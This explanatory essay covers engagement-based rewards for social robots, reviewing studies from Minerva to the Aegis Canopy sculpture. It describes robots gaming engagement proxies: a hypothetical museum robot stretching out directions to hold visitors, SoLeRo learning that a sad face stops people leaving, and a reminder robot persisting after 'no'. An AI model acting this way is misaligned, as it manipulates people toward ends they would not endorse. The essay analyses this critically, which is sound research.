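# Human engagement as a reward signal for social robots, and the risk of manipulation

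## Social robots, rewards and engagement

Social robots are physical machines built mainly to interact with people through speech, gaze, gesture or movement. They give directions in shopping malls, tutor children and remind older people to take their medicine. Some learn by trial and error. The robot acts, a program scores the result, and actions that score well become more frequent. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning and the score a reward. Designers have often based the reward on signs that people are engaged, such as how close they stand, how long they stay, where they look and how many turns they take in conversation.

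Suppose a robot in a museum's entrance hall receives one point for every minute somebody stays near it. It can greet people, answer questions, tell stories or ask questions of its own. Much of what it learns will be welcome. It will probably drop a greeting that makes people walk faster and keep a story that children like. But it may also learn to give directions to the cloakroom in instalments, because that could earn it five points, while a clear answer that lets the visitor leave earns only one or two. The robot learns only from its score, which counts the minutes people were glad to spend the same as those they stayed out of politeness.

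### Learning from reward

Akalin and Loutfi (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, require two things of a social robot: a body, and the ability to interact and communicate with people. That leaves out on-screen characters and industrial arms. Their survey describes learning in the standard vocabulary. At each time step the robot receives a *state*, a description of the situation (somebody is present, a metre and a half away, and has just asked a question). It takes an *action*. The situation changes and a number arrives, the *reward*. The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning means changing the policy so that the robot collects more reward over time. Strictly, what it tries to maximise is the expected *return*:

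Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at time t. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards.

With γ at 0.9, the robot in the hall earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 from a visitor who stays two minutes and about 4.1 from one who stays five. With γ at 0, it earns exactly 1 from each because only the first minute counts, so the answer in instalments has no advantage over the clear one. Designers rarely set γ that low. Akalin and Loutfi report values of 0.7 to 0.95 for robots that learn turn by turn, and 0.99 or more for robots that learn from each camera frame over long stretches. A point loses about half its value over two turns at 0.7, and over thirteen or fourteen turns at 0.95.

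To learn which actions bring reward, the robot has to try some whose value it doesn't yet know. This is called *exploration*. The simplest method picks a random action with some small probability ε and the action that currently looks best the rest of the time. The robot can therefore learn to answer in instalments without anyone programming it to. If it can pause or ask a question before it finishes an answer, it will eventually do so by chance, and the extra minutes of engagement will reinforce the behaviour. The robot can learn only behaviours that its available actions allow, and most of the robots in the survey chose from a small set of actions.

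A *bandit* is a simpler learner that picks one of several options, receives one reward and moves on. The method assumes that each choice has no effect on later situations. A robot that chooses among three greetings, one visitor at a time, can work this way. Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, used a bandit to tune a robot's manner of speaking in a Japanese shopping mall, where visitors differ widely and fixed rules are hard to write. The difference between a bandit and a multi-step learner matters for manipulation, because planning over many steps makes strategy possible. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that a recommender system cannot get a user addicted in a single step, but a capable one that optimises over many steps could shift the user gradually. Using a bandit does not rule out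 manipulation, though. If its one reward is the length of the whole visit, it will settle on whichever greeting keeps people longest, regardless of why they stay.

### Engagement and its proxies

Much of the early work on engagement in robotics used the term to mean more than staying in an interaction. In *Explorations in Engagement for Humans and Robots*, Sidner, Lee and colleagues defined it as the process by which people in an interaction start, maintain and end their perceived connection to each other, which makes a clean goodbye part of engagement. Their penguin robot, Mel, demonstrated an invention to visitors. When a visitor failed to take a turn in the conversation, Mel treated the silence as a sign of disengagement and asked whether the person wished to stop. It closed by offering to end the interaction, saying goodbye and looking away. *Automatic Context-Driven Inference of Engagement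 in HMI* (2022), a survey of how machines infer engagement, quotes a later definition by Bohus and colleagues that also includes abandoning, suspending and terminating an interaction.

Other researchers use "engagement" to mean a state of one person. In *When Should Robots Intervene?*, Hriscu, Bo and colleagues (2026) define it as a person's willingness to continue interacting with the robot. This definition is closer to what a designer wants to reward, but it leaves out the end of the interaction.

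Engagement is a person's involvement in an interaction, and a robot can only estimate it from outward signs. A sign used for this estimate, such as distance, time spent nearby, gaze or number of turns, is an *engagement proxy*. Proxies can underestimate or overestimate engagement. Hriscu and colleagues note that hospital staff divide their attention between a robot and critical tasks, so someone who barely looks at the robot may still be willing to keep using it. A person may also stand beside a robot for ten minutes only because they are waiting there for a friend. These errors arise because behaviour is only indirect evidence of engagement, and how far cameras and microphones can reduce them depends on the sensors and estimators.

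Such a signal is attractive because it is free, arrives continuously, and requires no effort from the visitor. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) makes a similar argument for human reactions in general. People produce them even when no machine is learning, so collecting them adds no burden. Deliberate scoring takes effort, and Akalin and Loutfi describe human teachers who give less and less feedback as they tire or get bored, and who praise more readily than they punish. An engagement proxy also scores visitors who leave without filling anything in. However, *EMPATHIC* predicts that natural reactions will carry less information than explicit teaching in the same amount of time and will be harder to interpret.

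### Engagement among other rewards

Akalin and Loutfi classify rewards in social robotics by their source. *Explicit feedback* is a judgement that a person gives deliberately, through a button, a screen or a touch sensor. In one experiment, people trained a robot dog by caressing it for good behaviour and tapping it for bad. *Implicit feedback* is spontaneous behaviour that the system converts into a score. One joke-telling robot learned from its listeners' laughs and smiles, and a storytelling robot learned from changes in estimated engagement. Akalin and Loutfi found that implicit feedback was the most widely used approach in the field, and it includes most of the engagement rewards they catalogue.

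The other two sources of reward don't require the person's opinion. With *intrinsic motivation*, the reward comes from the robot's own internal variables. A robot called Maggie had simulated needs, and its reward was the change in a "wellbeing" figure that fell as those needs grew. *Task performance* rewards a result achieved by the person or the robot. A robot bartender earned 350 points for serving a customer, lost two while a customer who was ready to order stood unattended, and lost one while a customer was interacting with it but had no drink yet. This is nearly the reverse of the museum robot's reward, because the bartender loses points for time spent with a customer.

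Designers also combine sources of reward. A robot tutor called Tega learned from a weighted sum of a child's engagement and progress in language. The classification alone is little help in predicting which robots will respect a refusal, because a robot can persist without an engagement reward. Brian, a robot that reminded people to eat, go for a walk or take their medicine, appears in the survey under task performance. When the user said "no", the drive behind the reminder stayed unsatisfied, so the robot kept trying.

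Newer work has added forms of feedback, but the basic problem remains. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, screened 199 records on robots that learn from people and kept 20, published between 2020 and 2025. Those robots learned from ratings, choices between alternatives, corrections and demonstrations. Some of this feedback was typed into a screen, and some was inferred from movement or brain signals. All of it has to become a single reward score before the algorithm can use it. Only one of the 20 studies measured trust and only one measured perceived safety, so there is little evidence on the effects a person might mind. Song and colleagues still consider it a central open question which observable signals a robot in a public place should be rewarded for.

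Long interactions can also make a robot look better than it is when researchers evaluate it. Akalin and Loutfi mention evaluations that use only objective measures, such as the number of turns and the length of the dialogue, and a robot that had learned to keep people from leaving would score well on these.

### Manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) distinguishes it from rational persuasion and coercion, and groups most accounts under three mechanisms: bypassing reason, trickery and pressure. Writers on AI tend to stress concealment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and Carroll and colleagues treat covertness as one way to distinguish it from persuasion.

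Concealment is too narrow a test of manipulation for a robot in a hall. Nagging and guilt trips happen openly, as the encyclopedia entry observes, yet people commonly call them manipulation. A robot that tells a departing child how lonely it will be is openly trying to get the child to stay. To cover both hidden and open cases, manipulation can be defined as influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement and that serves an end the person would not endorse.

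An interesting robot passes this test easily, because people who stay for a good story would say so if asked. Open persuasion also passes. A robot that mentions a free tour in ten minutes, when there really is one, gives the visitor a fact to weigh. An exercise coach is a harder case. Akalin and Loutfi describe a robot that adjusted its distance, its speed and what it said according to how many exercises a person completed. Someone who has signed up for coaching may well want to stop at the eighth repetition and be glad afterwards that the robot urged a ninth. The robot applies pressure, but toward the person's own goal. The person has agreed to be pushed through a workout, but not to be kept talking after it.

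The second part of the definition excludes manipulative tactics that serve a person's own ends. The encyclopedia entry describes a man who uses such a tactic to hold a friend to her own decision to leave an abusive partner, and suggests that he may still do something slightly wrong. Under the two-part definition, he does not manipulate her, and a coach that lies about someone's progress to get one more set out of them is only lying. This seems acceptable for judging engagement rewards, where the worry is about ends people don't share. A more practical difficulty is that no sensor can measure what a person would endorse. Asking people afterwards helps only partly. Carroll and colleagues warn that people may misunderstand how a system works, and that asking whether it changed their behaviour can itself prompt them to say yes.

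Neither part of the definition mentions intention. The encyclopedia entry describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out variations of a digital platform and keeps whichever ones hold users' engagement. Some of those it keeps could easily be ones we would call manipulative if a human had chosen them. Philosophers disagree about how to judge such cases. Some deny that manipulation needs a state of mind, some reserve the word for agents with intentions, and some trace the fault to a designer who took too little care. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation (2025)* applies the indifference account to automated systems. On this account, an influencer manipulates by using whatever method reaches the goal, without concern for whether it reveals reasons to the other person. This closely describes the museum robot, which receives its point for the minute regardless of the method it used. Carroll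 and colleagues add that a system's lack of human-like intent does not absolve its designers.

### Clinging

*Clinging* is robot behaviour that delays or discourages a person's leaving. It is easier to identify than manipulation, because an observer can record it without deciding what anyone would endorse. Not all clinging is manipulation. A robot that blocks a doorway clings without influencing anyone's judgement, and a robot that calls a visitor back for a forgotten umbrella is helping them. Manipulation can also occur without clinging, as when a robot flatters a shopper into buying a coat.

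Mel's offer to end the interaction is a fair example of the opposite. But Mel could also be pushy at the start. In a sample dialogue from Sidner and colleagues, a visitor declines the demonstration and Mel replies, "But it's really interesting. Come on. Try it!"

Hriscu and colleagues tested how people respond to a robot that comes closer to clinging. Their 32 volunteers played a nurse preparing a patient's tray in a mock hospital storeroom, once with each of two robots. One followed them about, offered help whenever they turned or moved, and asked them to look at it when they talked. The other mostly waited for a request or a sign of difficulty. On a five-point scale, people rated the robot that followed them clearly more intrusive (2.88 against 1.91), but their engagement scores barely differed (3.64 and 3.57). They split almost evenly over which robot they preferred, 14 to 15, with three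 undecided. Some of those who preferred the robot that followed them valued it as company.

The researchers wrote both behaviours by hand, so the experiment can't show that a reward would produce either one. But it does show how badly nearness could mislead as a proxy for engagement. A robot that follows people stays near them through its own movement, so a reward for nearness would reinforce every step, although the people in this study reported no more engagement and much more intrusion.

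Training a robot this way raises three questions. The first is whether a robot rewarded for engagement gets better at something people want. The second is whether that reward pushes real robots towards manipulation and clinging, or whether this happens mainly in thought experiments about museum halls. The third is whether explicit ratings would work better, or preference learning, in which the designer fits a reward to people's choices between alternatives and trains the robot on it.

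## How a robot measures engagement

All three questions depend on the number the robot receives. A sensor takes a reading, software extracts a feature from it, and an estimator turns the feature into a guess about the person. The program then averages the guesses over the duration of one action and uses the average, or something calculated from it, as the reward.

*Emotion and Memory Model for Social Robots* (Ahmad, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that earned rewards when children engaged with it. The robot, a 58-centimetre humanoid called NAO, played snakes and ladders with 24 children aged 10 to 12 and taught them words from an artificial language. After each event in the game, it commented in an encouraging, competitive or neutral tone. A camera took pictures while it spoke (the reading), and a standard detector searched each picture for eyes facing the camera (the feature).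 If the detector found eyes, the picture counted as the child looking at the robot (the estimate). If the child was looking for more than half of the comment (the averaging), the robot earned 0.25 points (the reward). A smile, a spoken reply, and a wave or fist earned another 0.25 each, so a comment could earn at most 1 point.

A bandit algorithm called Exp3 chose the tone. It keeps a weight for each option and picks options with higher weights more often. It also divides each reward by the probability of the choice that earned it, so that an option doesn't fall behind merely because the robot seldom tries it. By the fourth session, the algorithm had settled on neutral comments for all the children together. They looked at the robot about 49% longer in that session than in the third, which a designer watching only the gaze figures would have seen as a success, but they remembered 4.6 of the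 six new words, down from 5.7. Each session taught different words and the study had no control group, so the algorithm may have caused neither change.

### What the proxies capture

Distance and time nearby are the easiest proxies to measure. Depth cameras and infrared sensors can measure both, and infrared sensors provided the reward for one museum sculpture. Staying is some evidence of interest in an open hall, where people can easily walk away, but elsewhere it may only show that they are waiting. *RoboCafé in the Open* (Pineda, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026) studied a talking coffee robot over 12 days in a university building. The median time from its greeting to the announcement that the order was ready was 172 seconds, and half of all orders fell between 168 and 176 seconds. Time spent near that robot would therefore mostly have reflected how long the coffee took to make.

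Gaze is more informative, because people usually look at whatever has their attention. Many systems use head pose instead when the camera can't resolve the eyes. But the meaning of a look depends on what the person is doing. Perugia, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues (2021), in *I Can See it in Your Eyes*, put eye-tracking glasses on people for three sessions with a robot head called Furhat. In each session, people played a cooperative geography game with the robot and chatted with it briefly before and after. In the chats, looking away was a sign that people found the robot uncanny. During the game, those who looked at the robot more performed worse, and the best predictor of engagement was gaze at the object of shared attention. Rewarding the robot for eye contact during the game would therefore have given it less reward for the most engaged players.

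A steady gaze at the robot can also be a misleading sign of engagement. Perugia and colleagues review an experiment in which people looked longer at the eyes of a lifelike android than at those of a human girl, possibly because the android was unsettling. *User Experience Estimation in Human-Robot Interaction Via Multi-Instance Learning* (2025) notes that someone can hold eye contact while uncomfortable or frustrated. Some people with severe cognitive impairment look for a long time at whatever is in front of them, according to *Interaction design for socially assistive robots for people with developmental disabilities* (2023).

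Facial expression and posture change quickly, which suits a robot that needs a reward every few seconds. But people smile at many things besides the robot. In the snakes and ladders study, Ahmad and colleagues fixed the dice so that every child won the first and third games and lost the second and fourth. The children smiled most in the two games they won, although only the third differed significantly from the losing games. If the robot had happened to use one tone more often in the winning games, a reward based on smiles would have favoured that tone, even though the children were smiling because they had won. Posture has the same weakness, since a listener may lean back because the story is dull or because the chair is comfortable.

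Speech turns require more effort from the person than standing or looking. In *See You Later, Alligator* (2025), 29 people did a task with a robot that made small talk. Seventeen of them asked it 99 questions, and only seven of those were requests to repeat or clarify something, so few of the questions came from confusion. Nineteen people kept chatting after the robot's last task request. Courtesy may explain more of the talk than confusion does. One participant in a related study, *You Might Like It* (2023), said that "if something's talking to me, I feel like I typically talk back".

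Some turns aren't meant for the robot. Most voice agents wait for a silence and then respond to whatever came before it, even an "uh huh" or a remark to a friend. In *Everything Counts*, Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář (2025) analysed recordings of museum visitors with a Pepper robot and of people at home with a voice assistant, and found that both groups adapted their talk to the risk of triggering a response. A turn count can also keep rising when nobody is listening. One RoboCafé customer told the robot to stop speaking and turned its speaker off, but the software kept generating replies and logging them as spoken. A reward based on the number of turns could have counted those replies too. A later section compares this kind of reward with explicit ratings.

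Return visits are the hardest of these proxies to explain by politeness, because the person has already left and chooses to come back. They are also the slowest, because the reward arrives days after the behaviour that earned it. The robot must also recognise who has returned. Pineda and colleagues counted 40 return visits by 15 of their 108 customers. The robot recognised only 16 of these visits, because it relied on e-mail addresses that people mistyped or made up. One regular customer entered gibberish every time, so the robot always greeted them as a newcomer.

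Customers may also return because they want coffee. The robot answered a median of six utterances on first visits and 0.5 on return visits. Three customers made more than half of the return visits, and only a terse version of the robot ran in the last week, so fading interest in conversation is just one possible reason for the drop. *Affective and Conversational Predictors of Re-Engagement in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) found that students' intention to talk to a humanoid robot again was strongly associated with how interesting and natural the conversation had been. Changes in how pleasant or creepy the robot seemed did not predict that intention. If actual returns follow the same pattern, they are better evidence of interest in the conversation than of comfort with the robot.

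### A model that scores video

A designer can ask people to judge engagement and train a network to reproduce their judgements, instead of choosing cues by hand. Del Duchetto, Baxter and Hanheide (2020), in *Are you still with me?*, did this with video from the head camera of a tour-guide robot in a public museum. Three coders, all familiar with the robot, moved a joystick up and down as they watched to show how engaged the visitors appeared. Together they covered 94 recordings, nearly six hours of video. The coders agreed moderately about engagement at a given moment and better about a longer stretch, with an average rank correlation of 0.56 when the researchers smoothed the ratings over one second and 0.72 over 26 seconds.

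The model has two main parts. The first, ResNeXt-50, is an image-recognition network that the researchers took already trained and left unchanged. It reduces each frame to 2,048 numbers. The second, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), processes ten frames in a row, about one second of video, and carries information forward from frame to frame. A final layer converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The researchers trained the model to predict the coder's rating at the last of the ten frames. Each estimate takes at most 50 milliseconds, so the model can score every new frame.

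On recordings not used in training, the mean squared error was 0.126, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. How good that is depends on how the ratings were distributed. A model that always predicted 0.5 would have a mean squared error of 0.083 if the ratings were spread evenly over the scale, and 0.25 if they were all 0 or 1.

In a second, more encouraging test, the researchers ran the model, without retraining, on 54 interactions with a different robot in a different place. They tested whether its score could separate moments of interaction from breakdowns and from the time before and after. The area under the curve was 0.88, meaning that a randomly chosen moment of interaction outscored a randomly chosen other moment 88% of the time. This is an easier task than grading how engaged somebody is. As evidence that the model does more than detect people,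 the researchers present three frames in which people stood nearby without engaging. These frames scored 0.58, 0.53 and 0.19, compared with 0.75 or more in their examples of high engagement.

The model estimates how engaged a group would look to people who know the robot and are watching without sound. Del Duchetto and colleagues proposed using this score as a reward, on the working hypothesis that higher, sustained engagement means the robot acted well. A robot tour guide later learned from the score.

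### Social signals as a reward

Ritschel, Baur and André (2017), a group at Augsburg University, kept the separate cues visible in *Adapting a Robot's Linguistic Style Based on Socially-Aware Reinforcement Learning*. Their robot, called Reeti, described characters from *Alice in Wonderland* and learned how extraverted its listener wanted it to sound. It hedged and stuttered at the introverted end of its range, and talked more, repeated itself and used words like "buddy" at the extraverted end.

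A Kinect depth camera tracked the listener's head and body. A Bayesian network, a model that combines uncertain pieces of evidence into a probability, weighed cues such as a tilted head, a glance away, crossed arms and a forward lean. It produced an engagement value every 200 milliseconds, which the program averaged over five seconds. The reward for a description was the change in engagement while the robot gave it:

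Rₜ = Eₜ − Eₜ₋₁

Eₜ is the estimate after description t and Eₜ₋₁ the estimate just before it. If the descriptions follow one another directly and later rewards count in full, the intermediate values cancel and the rewards add up to the final engagement minus the initial engagement. Unlike with a point per minute, the robot then gets no more reward for keeping a listener mildly interested for an hour than for a minute. In their simulation, however, the researchers also gave the robot 0.5 points whenever engagement held steady, so longer interactions again bring more reward.

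The robot distinguished five levels of engagement and five of extraversion, which makes 25 states, and could raise, lower or maintain its extraversion. It used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state, and explored at random 20% of the time. The researchers simulated 30 users for 30 descriptions each and changed every user's preferred style at steps 15 and 26. Without noise, the average reward approached 0.5, the bonus for steady engagement, because the robot found the right style and kept it. The average dipped after each change and then recovered. With noise, individual rewards were more often negative, but the average rarely fell below zero unless the noise was heavy.

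The researchers had programmed the simulated users to become more engaged whenever the style suited them, so the result supports the learning algorithm but does not show whether a real listener's posture reveals a preference for the extraverted style. The live prototype had about three minutes of material, enough for roughly 30 introverted descriptions or 10 extraverted ones, and its designers expected real experiments to need more.

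### Errors that averaging leaves in place

*Socially-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Human-Robot Interaction* (Ritschel, 2018) lists the kinds of noise in such a reward. People may react to something other than the robot, cameras have a limited field of view, the software that interprets the images only approximates what people are doing, and preferences change. Much of this noise is tolerable because errors unrelated to the robot's choice of action tend to cancel over many trials, so the better action still has the higher average reward.

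The measured reward for an action is the person's true engagement, plus a bias caused by the action itself, plus random noise. More data reduces only the noise, so the robot ends up choosing the action with the largest sum of engagement and bias.

Suppose two visitors each spend four minutes with the museum robot from the previous section. One listens to a story about a model ship, looks mostly at the ship, and leaves pleased when the story ends. The other asks where the cloakroom is, gets the answer a piece at a time, and watches the robot's face for a chance to leave. At one point per minute, each visitor earns the robot 4 points, so the reward doesn't favour the story. The designer tries to fix this by adding a point for each minute a visitor looks at the robot. The first visitor looked at it for one minute and the second for three and a half. The totals become 5 and 7.5, so the robot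 learns to give directions a piece at a time.

Novelty biases measures of engagement, and the bias changes over time. Perugia and colleagues cite two studies in which children looked at a robot less over a single session, which the researchers in both studies interpreted as falling engagement. *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* (2025) reports that fewer people stood up promptly at a robot's request in a second session than in the first. It gives two possible explanations, that the novelty faded and that people become less polite with familiarity. Either would mean that early scores were inflated. Such declines aren't universal, since gaze rose in Ahmad and colleagues' fourth session.

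A robot that learns day by day can easily mistake the effect of novelty for the effect of whatever it tried first. RoboCafé took a median of 13.5 orders a day when it made small talk and 8 when it kept to business, but novelty may explain the difference, because all the small-talk days in the analysis fell in the first two weeks and the third week was all business. Mixing both styles within each day would remove this problem. It wouldn't help when people have no choice about taking part, since that affects every style alike. The children in the snakes and ladders study played on days their school had assigned, so their attendance didn't show whether they wanted to be there.

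Engagement is also hard to measure in groups. Del Duchetto and colleagues' model gives one score for everyone in view, so a delighted child and a bored parent get the same score. Their recordings showed 2.4 people on average. At RoboCafé, 46% of orders came from customers with companions. The robot answered a median of eight utterances in those orders, compared with two when the customer was alone, but it couldn't tell who had spoken.

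### People whose engagement looks different

Estimators also make larger errors for some people than for others. *Video-based Analysis Reveals Atypical Social Gaze in People with Autism Spectrum Disorder* (2024) measured how much of the time people looked at a human examiner. The figure was 41% for autistic participants with markedly atypical gaze and 67% for the control group. Autistic participants without markedly atypical gaze looked at the examiner about as much as the control group did, so a single correction for autism would be wrong for many of the autistic participants. *An Interactive Robotic Framework to Facilitate Sensory Experiences for Children with ASD* (2019) instead combined gaze with smiles, vocalisations, unprompted imitation of the robot and interactions that the child started. In one of its examples, a girl excited by a dancing robot drew her parent's attention to it.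 A reward for gaze at the robot would have dropped if she turned to her parent.

Quiet attention is easy to mistake for boredom. *An Edge-Host-Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (2026) reports a dementia-care trial in which most participants kept looking at the robot or its tablet even when they said little. Counting conversational turns would have missed these participants, though long looks are ambiguous in this group too.

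*Engagement Estimation in Human-Robot and Human-Human Interactions across Domain, Age and Culture* (Funk, Withanage Don and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent comparison of estimators, an open competition. The organisers scored entries on adult conversations by their agreement with human annotators, with 1 being perfect. The best entry reached 0.82 on conversations in English, French and German, and 0.80 on Indonesian, Spanish, Italian and Arabic, for which the organisers had supplied no training data. The best result on Japanese and Chinese conversations was 0.66, even though the organisers had supplied training data for them, so an unfamiliar language can't fully explain the lower score. People in those recordings may show engagement differently, or the annotators may have judged it differently.

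Engagement was harder still to estimate in children with robots. The overall winner, built on large multimodal language models, reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.46 for social engagement and 0.51 for engagement in play. The organisers' own text-based model scored about zero for social engagement, as they had expected, because most of the children played silently. Even these scores somewhat overstate the models' performance, since the organisers tested them only on moments in the child recordings where all annotators agreed.

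### Checking estimators against the people themselves

General-purpose models could replace specialised estimators, but they performed poorly in the 2025 tests. In *HRIBench* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the best of 11 vision-language models, which take both images and text, answered 48% of questions about non-verbal cues correctly, compared with 98% for a human. Gaze direction was a particular weakness. The most accurate model also took about 42 seconds per question, although a late reward does less harm than a late reply. In *Vision Large Language Models Are Good Noise Handlers in Engagement Analysis* (2025), which didn't use robot data, open models sorted people into engagement classes with at most 40% accuracy. Newer models have probably narrowed these gaps.

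Most of these benchmarks use observers' labels, and if those labels are wrong, predicting them more accurately won't help a robot measure engagement. *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' ratings with people's own reports. Five models received transcripts of 25 older adults talking with a Furhat robot and filled in the same questionnaire as the adults, but from the robot's perspective. The models' enjoyment ratings correlated positively with the people's own (0.46 to 0.72, depending on the model), but their comfort ratings correlated negatively (−0.44 to −0.67). The models rated all seven people who had reported both high enjoyment and high strangeness as comfortable.

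The comfort result rests on a single questionnaire item, about strangeness, that the researchers scored in reverse. In artificial conversations they also tried, the strangeness ratings moved exactly opposite to the other four items, but this is weak support because hostile conversations might reasonably seem stranger than happy ones. Their live pilot had only four participants, all lab members. Two of them discussed consciousness with a NAO robot and rated the strangeness of the experience 5 out of 5, while the model running the robot rated it 1, a gap that is harder to explain away. The model did cut its enjoyment rating from 4 to 2 when another participant said they'd had a hard day and didn't want to talk to it.

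## Robots trained on engagement in public places

Museums are a good place to test whether a robot can learn from such rough estimates. Visitors arrive all day, nobody tells them how to behave, and they can leave whenever they like. Researchers ran trials of this kind in 1998, in 2018 and in the winter of 2021–22, with rewards that ranged from how close people were to the output of the video model described above.

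### Minerva gathers a crowd

Minerva, a wheeled tour-guide robot with a movable face, spent two weeks in a Smithsonian museum in 1998. Thrun, Beetz and colleagues (2000), in *Probabilistic Algorithms and the Interactive Museum Tour-Guide Robot Minerva*, report that it drove more than 44 kilometres and interacted with thousands of people, some of them over the web. Learning was a small part of the project and took place between tours, when the robot had to gather an audience for the next one.

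Each of Minerva's attempts to attract people lasted about a minute. The robot could change its facial expression, move its head and say different things, some friendly and some not. Its reward rose as people came nearer, but it received a penalty if they came too close. The learning algorithm ignored the later effects of each action, which makes it close to a bandit algorithm.

Minerva made 201 of these one-minute attempts, less than three and a half hours in total. Friendly acts drew more people than unfriendly ones, but there was too little data to judge any single act. Split among ten different acts, the attempts would give only about 20 trials each, and crowds in the hall also come and go for reasons unrelated to the robot's expression.

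Visitors' proximity was a better reward for Minerva, a tour-guide robot, than it would be for most robots, because Minerva's job was to attract people. Learning stopped once the tour began, so the robot was not rewarded for keeping visitors there. The penalty only discouraged crowding. A visitor who backed away because the robot was annoying affected the score in the same way as one who left to catch a bus.

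MIT Media Lab's *Socially Learning Robot* describes SoLeRo, a later robot that tried out facial expressions on the public at a New York street fair, part of the World Science Festival. Its reward was the number of nearby faces looking at it, measured with a Kinect. SoLeRo learned by trial and error that a sad face "makes people not want to leave", which is clinging in the sense defined earlier. Its makers published the work in 2014 under a title about nobody leaving a sad DragonBot.

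The two results may be compatible. Minerva was rewarded for attracting people, while SoLeRo's makers wanted to keep people who had already come. A smile could be better for attracting people and a sad face for keeping them. In both cases, the designers had supplied the expression that worked best, and training only selected it.

### A sculpture in Toronto

The learning system at the Royal Ontario Museum in 2018 was a sculpture called *Aegis Canopy*. It hung about 1.8 metres above the floor, and each of its 24 nodes had six flexible fronds, a pair of vibrating wings, a bright lamp and an infrared sensor. It was a robot only in a loose sense, but its sole function was to move and light up in response to people.

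*Learning to Engage with Interactive Systems* (Meng, Lin and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of running the installation. In the architects' version, when a visitor triggered a sensor, the wings, lamp and fronds at that node responded, and the response then spread from node to node out to the edges. Fixed settings controlled the timing and brightness. In the learning version, an algorithm kept changing 11 of those settings. One was the time a lamp took to brighten, which the architects had set at 1.5 seconds and the algorithm could set anywhere from zero to five. Another was the delay before the response spread to the next node.

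Each sensor gave a reading between 0, when nothing was within 80 centimetres, and 1, when something was 10 centimetres away. The program averaged the readings over about two seconds and added up all 24 sensors:

r(t) = o₁(t+1) + o₂(t+1) + … + o₂₄(t+1)

Here r(t) is the reward for the action at time t, and oᵢ(t+1) is the average reading of sensor i just afterwards. Visitors produced a small reading by standing underneath a sensor and a large one by reaching up, so the reward depended on both how many visitors there were and how active they were. For example, six people standing still with readings of 0.1 each would produce the same reward as one person reaching up with a reading of 0.6.

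The algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), suits actions that are quantities rather than choices from a list. It trains two neural networks. The *critic* takes the sensor readings and the 11 settings and predicts the return. The *actor* takes the readings and outputs the settings. After each two-second step, the system stored the readings, the settings, the reward and the next readings. About every 20 seconds, it trained both networks on random samples of these stored steps. Training moved the critic's prediction for each step towards that step's reward plus 0.99 times the critic's prediction for the next step. It adjusted the actor's weights to raise the critic's prediction. The system explored by adding random noise to the actor's weights.

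With a discount factor of 0.99 and steps of two seconds, a reward a little over two minutes away counted half as much as an immediate one, so the algorithm could in principle have learned actions that were rewarded later in a visit.

The researchers ran the two versions on weekday afternoons, in randomly scheduled slots of an hour or an hour and a half. The architects' version ran for 15.5 hours and the learning version for 15. The learning version nearly doubled the average count of active interactions, meaning moments when something came within 35 centimetres of a sensor. Its average engagement score was also higher, but the difference came from the highest-scoring quarter of the minutes. In the other three quarters, the two versions scored about the same.

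Meng and colleagues estimated the number of people in the space from video and found nearly the same average for both versions, with no significant difference (p = 0.92). The average number of people in a space equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by their average length of stay. If the random slots made arrivals about equal, visitors stayed about as long with either version and did more while they were there. Longer stays would also have raised the reward, so this is mild evidence that the sculpture did not learn to keep people there, though it may have lacked the means to do so.

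Visitors who filled in a questionnaire seemed to like the learning version better. Its average likeability was 4.48 out of 5, against 4.09 for the architects' version, but only 15 people rated one version and 14 the other. The reported p-value of 0.05 fits a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.10. The questionnaire also had four other scales, none of which showed a significant difference. Testing five scales raises the odds that one will show a borderline result by chance, so the likeability result is weak evidence.

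#### Whether the sculpture learned anything

It is harder to tell whether learning produced these differences. The learning version drew more active interaction from the beginning, when its algorithm had started from random weights and had hardly had time to learn. The gap widened over the following weeks, as it would if the algorithm were learning, but Meng and colleagues say they can't exclude causes unrelated to the sculpture. By the end, the algorithm had not settled on any preferred settings.

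It also had little experience to learn from, about 27,000 two-second steps over fifteen hours. In the researchers' simulator, where virtual visitors walked towards the brightest lamp, the same algorithm needed 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps each to converge on the best policy, and real visitors are much less predictable.

A simpler explanation is that variety itself interested people. The architects' version always responded with the same timing, while the learning version kept changing. At one point its lights raced back and forth between the nodes while its wings and fronds moved, and the researchers thought it looked like a thunderstorm. As the next experiment, Meng and colleagues propose adding a third version that picks its settings at random, which would separate the effect of variety from that of learning.

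The signal was also less stable than the formula suggests, because visitors could touch the sculpture and turn its sensors, and a blocked sensor gave a nearly constant reading whoever was underneath. Before comparing the versions, the researchers removed blocked sensors and reset the baselines of the others, using stretches of video with nobody in view. However, the algorithm had learned from the uncalibrated readings. A sensor stuck at 0.5 all day does little harm, because it adds 0.5 to every reward. A sensor that gets stuck in the middle of the afternoon does more harm, because it makes the settings tried next look better than they were.

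People also sometimes raised their hands for reasons other than interaction. One man didn't know what to do until a woman beside him reached up, and he copied her. The sensors hung too high for small children, so a child's interest hardly registered until a parent lifted the child up. Calibration can't fix these problems, and the outcome measures shared them because they came from the same sensors as the reward. Only the video count and the questionnaire were independent of the sensors.

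### Lindsey and the longer tour

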